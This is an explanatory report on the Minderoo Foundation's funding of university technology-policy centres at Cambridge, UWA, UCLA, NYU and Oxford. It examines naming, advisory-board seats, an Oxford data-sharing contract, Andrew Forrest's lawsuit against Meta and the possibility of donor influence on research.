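All five programmes carried Minderoo's name at launch, and the foundation had closer ties than the name to at least two of them. One of its executives sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board in two of the three years for which a membership list is available. At Oxford, the foundation received application forms for review. Neither arrangement proves that Minderoo influenced a research finding.

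### Names

| Member | What carried Minderoo's name | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | A new centre | None by December 2026 |
| UWA | A new lab | Became the UWA Tech & Policy Lab |
| UCLA | An initiative inside an existing centre | Unknown |
| NYU | An initiative, and Meredith Whittaker's professorship | Unknown; the initiative has probably ended |
| Oxford | A grant fund, jointly with the university | "AI Governance Fund" in the 2022 call |

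The tie to the funder was strongest at Cambridge and UWA, where the whole organisation was named after it. Cambridge's researchers published under that name, and the centre's email address at CRASSH began with "minderoo". At UCLA, the parent centre had its own name, so it could finish the initiative without renaming itself. At NYU, the funder's name was in Whittaker's job title.

Even after Minderoo had adopted the new name for UWA's lab, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy still described Julia Powles as director of the "Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab" in its report for the year to March 2022. The university probably dropped "Minderoo" from the name because the foundation's gifts had ended, but no stated reason has been found for this change or the one at Oxford.

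Cambridge has kept the Minderoo name throughout. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy still used it on its homepage in December 2026, five months after announcing its new gift and move to CISL.

Naming a centre after its funder discloses the funding, though it can also look like a loss of independence. Readers of a Cambridge report can see from the name who has paid for the centre, whereas readers of the UWA lab's current work have to look up the lab's history to learn that Minderoo once funded it.

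### The advisory board at Cambridge

The centre's 2021/22 report lists nine board members. They included Sarah Wynn-Williams, chief executive of Frontier Technology, and Powles, the network's designer, who worked for UWA rather than Minderoo.

The other seven had no obvious tie to Minderoo beyond the centre. John Naughton, who chaired the board, had founded the centre with Steven Connor. Diane Coyle and David Runciman were Cambridge professors, of public policy and politics respectively. Emily Bell and Richard Danbury taught journalism, at Columbia University and at City, University of London, and Sheila Hayman made documentaries.

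A year later the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy listed only those seven, without explaining why Wynn-Williams and Powles had gone. The foundation kept funding the centre that year, so a seat on the board doesn't seem to have been a condition of its funding. However, the lists give no dates of service, so there may have been some overlap if a member left partway through the year.

Minderoo was represented on the board again in the report for 2023/24. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy still listed seven members, but Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, and Emma McDonald, acting executive director of Impact Missions at Minderoo, had replaced Bell and Runciman. McDonald also had relevant experience, having advised an Australian cabinet minister on media and digital platforms and directed public affairs at the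 Australian Broadcasting Corporation, according to the centre's staff profile, *Emma McDonald*.

All three annual reports list the board under "Governance", but none describes its powers, how often it met or who appointed its members. University advisory boards normally comment on plans and make introductions, while the director and the university control hiring, spending and publication. Nothing in the reports suggests that this board could overrule Gina Neff, the executive director, or block a study.

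Minderoo could still have influenced the centre without a vote. It was the main funder, so the centre's director would have had good reason to listen if someone from the foundation commented on the next year's plans. A board member may also hear about projects before the public does. Minutes or terms of reference would show how much this mattered in practice, but neither seems to be public.

In 2021/22, four of the nine board members had links to the *Guardian* or its sister paper, the *Observer*, more than had links to Minderoo. Bell was a trustee of the Scott Trust, which owned the *Guardian*, and Danbury sat on the trust's panel for editorial complaints. Naughton wrote for the *Observer*, and Powles had been a contributing editor at the *Guardian*. Bell, Danbury and Naughton were also listed for 2022/23, when the *Guardian* got the exclusive on the centre's audit of police facial recognition.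 The audit was a good story in its own right, and a seat on the board is not enough to infer a favour, whether the seat is held by someone linked to the *Guardian* or by Minderoo.

No list of board members has been found for the period after March 2024, so it is unknown whether Minderoo has had a seat since its 2026 gift, or whether the board continued after the move to CISL.

### Who chose the projects at Oxford?

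Oxford's fund was open to applicants, and the best evidence of Minderoo's part in choosing among them is the university's *Data Sharing Agreement* (2020), a four-page contract about applicants' personal data.

The contract states that the university and the foundation had "agreed to collaborate on a scheme to award funding". Oxford would share the contents of application forms, including names, contact details and information about each applicant's past and future work. The forms might also contain sensitive data about an applicant's personal, social or economic circumstances. The only purpose the contract gives for sharing the data is "to review applications for funding".

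Victoria McGuinness, Oxford's head of cultural programming and partnerships, signed the contract on 8 December 2020. Alice Dawkins, a policy and partnerships adviser in Frontier Technology, signed for Minderoo on 2 February 2021. The earliest known deadline for applications was three months later, though the contract also covers any data the two sides had already shared.

The contract is inconsistent about Minderoo's role under British data protection law, in which a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data and a "processor" handles the data on a controller's instructions. The background section calls Oxford the controller and Minderoo the processor. But clause 1.1 calls both controllers, and clause 1.2 holds both to a controller's duties. Later clauses allow for joint controllers and for a switch to standard controller-to-controller terms.

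"Processor" therefore looks like a drafting mistake, perhaps left over from a template. Another clause is also a poor fit. It bars the parties from sending data outside the European Economic Area except as the law permits, but the foundation was in Western Australia.

The contract shows that Minderoo was meant to do more than provide the money. But it names no panel, voting rule or veto, so it doesn't show who picked the winners, even if Minderoo was a controller. Minderoo's staff might have scored applications alongside Oxford's, commented on a shortlist, approved the final list, or read the forms without having any say.

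The grants were small, so controlling the fund would have given Frontier Technology little influence over scholarship on technology. The information in the forms may have been more useful to it, because a campaigning unit would benefit from knowing who was planning to study what.

No similar document has come to light for the other members.

### Andrew Forrest's case against Meta

Forrest has been in dispute with Meta, the owner of Facebook, since before the network of university centres existed. Scammers have used his image in Facebook advertisements for bogus investments since 2019, and his lawyers put the company on notice that year.

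Forrest first tried the courts in both countries. The Australian criminal case ended in April 2024 when federal prosecutors decided not to proceed, according to the Australian Financial Review's *What Forrest's fight with Meta reveals about taking on big tech* (2024). Forrest told the paper that the platforms "act as if they're beyond the law", which is close to Minderoo's 2020 theme of "tackling lawlessness".

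The American case is a civil suit that is still running. Forrest is suing in his own name, and *Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California about the exchange of evidence, does not list the foundation as a party. Forrest alleges that Meta was negligent in letting the advertisements run. Meta's main defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects internet firms from liability for what their users post. Forrest argues that Meta's automated tools helped shape the advertisements and choose who saw them, which would make the company more than a host.

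Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss Forrest's US lawsuit against Meta (Stempel, *Meta must face Australian billionaire Forrest’s US lawsuit*, Reuters, June 2024). On 10 August 2026, Pitts ruled that Meta had destroyed essential data or allowed it to be erased. AFP reported that he called this "gross negligence" but did not find that Meta had intended any harm.

The ruling should help Forrest at trial. The judge will tell the jury to treat each missing record as a case in which Meta's tools helped create the scam advertisement, according to Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026). Meta must also pay Forrest's fees and costs. Forrest called the company "a corporate bully" in a statement after the ruling.

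Meta can still win the case, which was at a preliminary stage when AFP reported the ruling. The company was expected to ask for its dismissal under Section 230 at a hearing before the end of 2026. No result of that hearing was known by early December.

### Could the funder have shaped the research?

Donor influence is a more serious concern here than it usually is with rich patrons, because Minderoo paid for research on technology companies while running its own campaigns against them. Its co-founder was in a legal fight with one of the largest, and Wynn-Williams led the campaigning unit while also advising the Cambridge centre. The foundation could have influenced the research without telling anyone what to write, by choosing people who already agreed with it, renewing the grants it liked and leaving other questions unfunded. The body of work could then lean towards the funder's view even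 if every study were honest.

Some of the Cambridge centre's topics matched Minderoo's. The Minderoo Foundation planned its metaverse fund in 2022, and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy listed the harms of extended reality, the technology behind the metaverse, among its research topics for 2023. By March 2024 the centre had publicised a warning that the metaverse put children at risk. Minderoo also backed whistleblowers, and in May 2022 the centre devoted a full day of events to Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, including a public talk for 200 people.

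These matches are suggestive but weak evidence. Haugen was famous, and many researchers without Minderoo money were interested in the metaverse. The centre's accounts don't connect any payment to either topic. Naughton had been working on technology and democracy at Cambridge before Minderoo's funding began, so shared interests may explain why Minderoo chose the centre.

Much of the centre's other work had no obvious benefit for Forrest. Its best-known audit was about the police, and its work with the Trades Union Congress was about employers. It also consulted or worked with technology companies, including Amazon Web Services and the dating app Bumble, on Britain's Online Safety Bill. Academic research is also unlikely to decide the lawsuit, which depends on records inside Meta's own systems. If the funding helped Forrest at all, it was probably by making the public and legislators more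 critical of companies like Meta.

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy called itself independent in its 2023/24 report, which also lists McDonald on the board, and it still does so on its homepage. That description is fair if it means that academics choose their methods and publish what they find. But Minderoo provided most of the centre's money in the one year with full accounts, so it is harder to accept that the centre doesn't depend on the foundation.

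University gift rules offer some protection, because they generally let universities turn down a donor and leave academic decisions to academics. They are better at stopping a donor from dictating a conclusion than from funding only people it agrees with. Whatever rules Oxford applied did not keep the funder away from the applications. The Oxford contract seems to be the only public agreement between Minderoo and the five hosts.

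Minderoo's defenders can also point to the network's original purpose of offsetting industry money. This is a good argument about the field as a whole, which is healthier with several kinds of funder than when it relies on company money. It doesn't help much with any single study, because studies biased in one direction don't make a study biased in the other more accurate.

The Cambridge annual reports and the Oxford contract record no case in which Minderoo changed, delayed or suppressed a finding. This is only mildly reassuring, because such pressure would be more likely to show up in emails or in the memories of former staff. A better test is whether the centre produced research that was awkward for its funder. The closest it seems to have come is a short film on the environmental damage caused by making smartphones, which involves mining, though not necessarily of Fortescue's iron ore.

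Readers can tell from the centre's name that Minderoo paid for it, but not that the foundation's co-founder is suing Meta. Any study of Meta by the centre's researchers should therefore disclose the lawsuit, which would take only a sentence.
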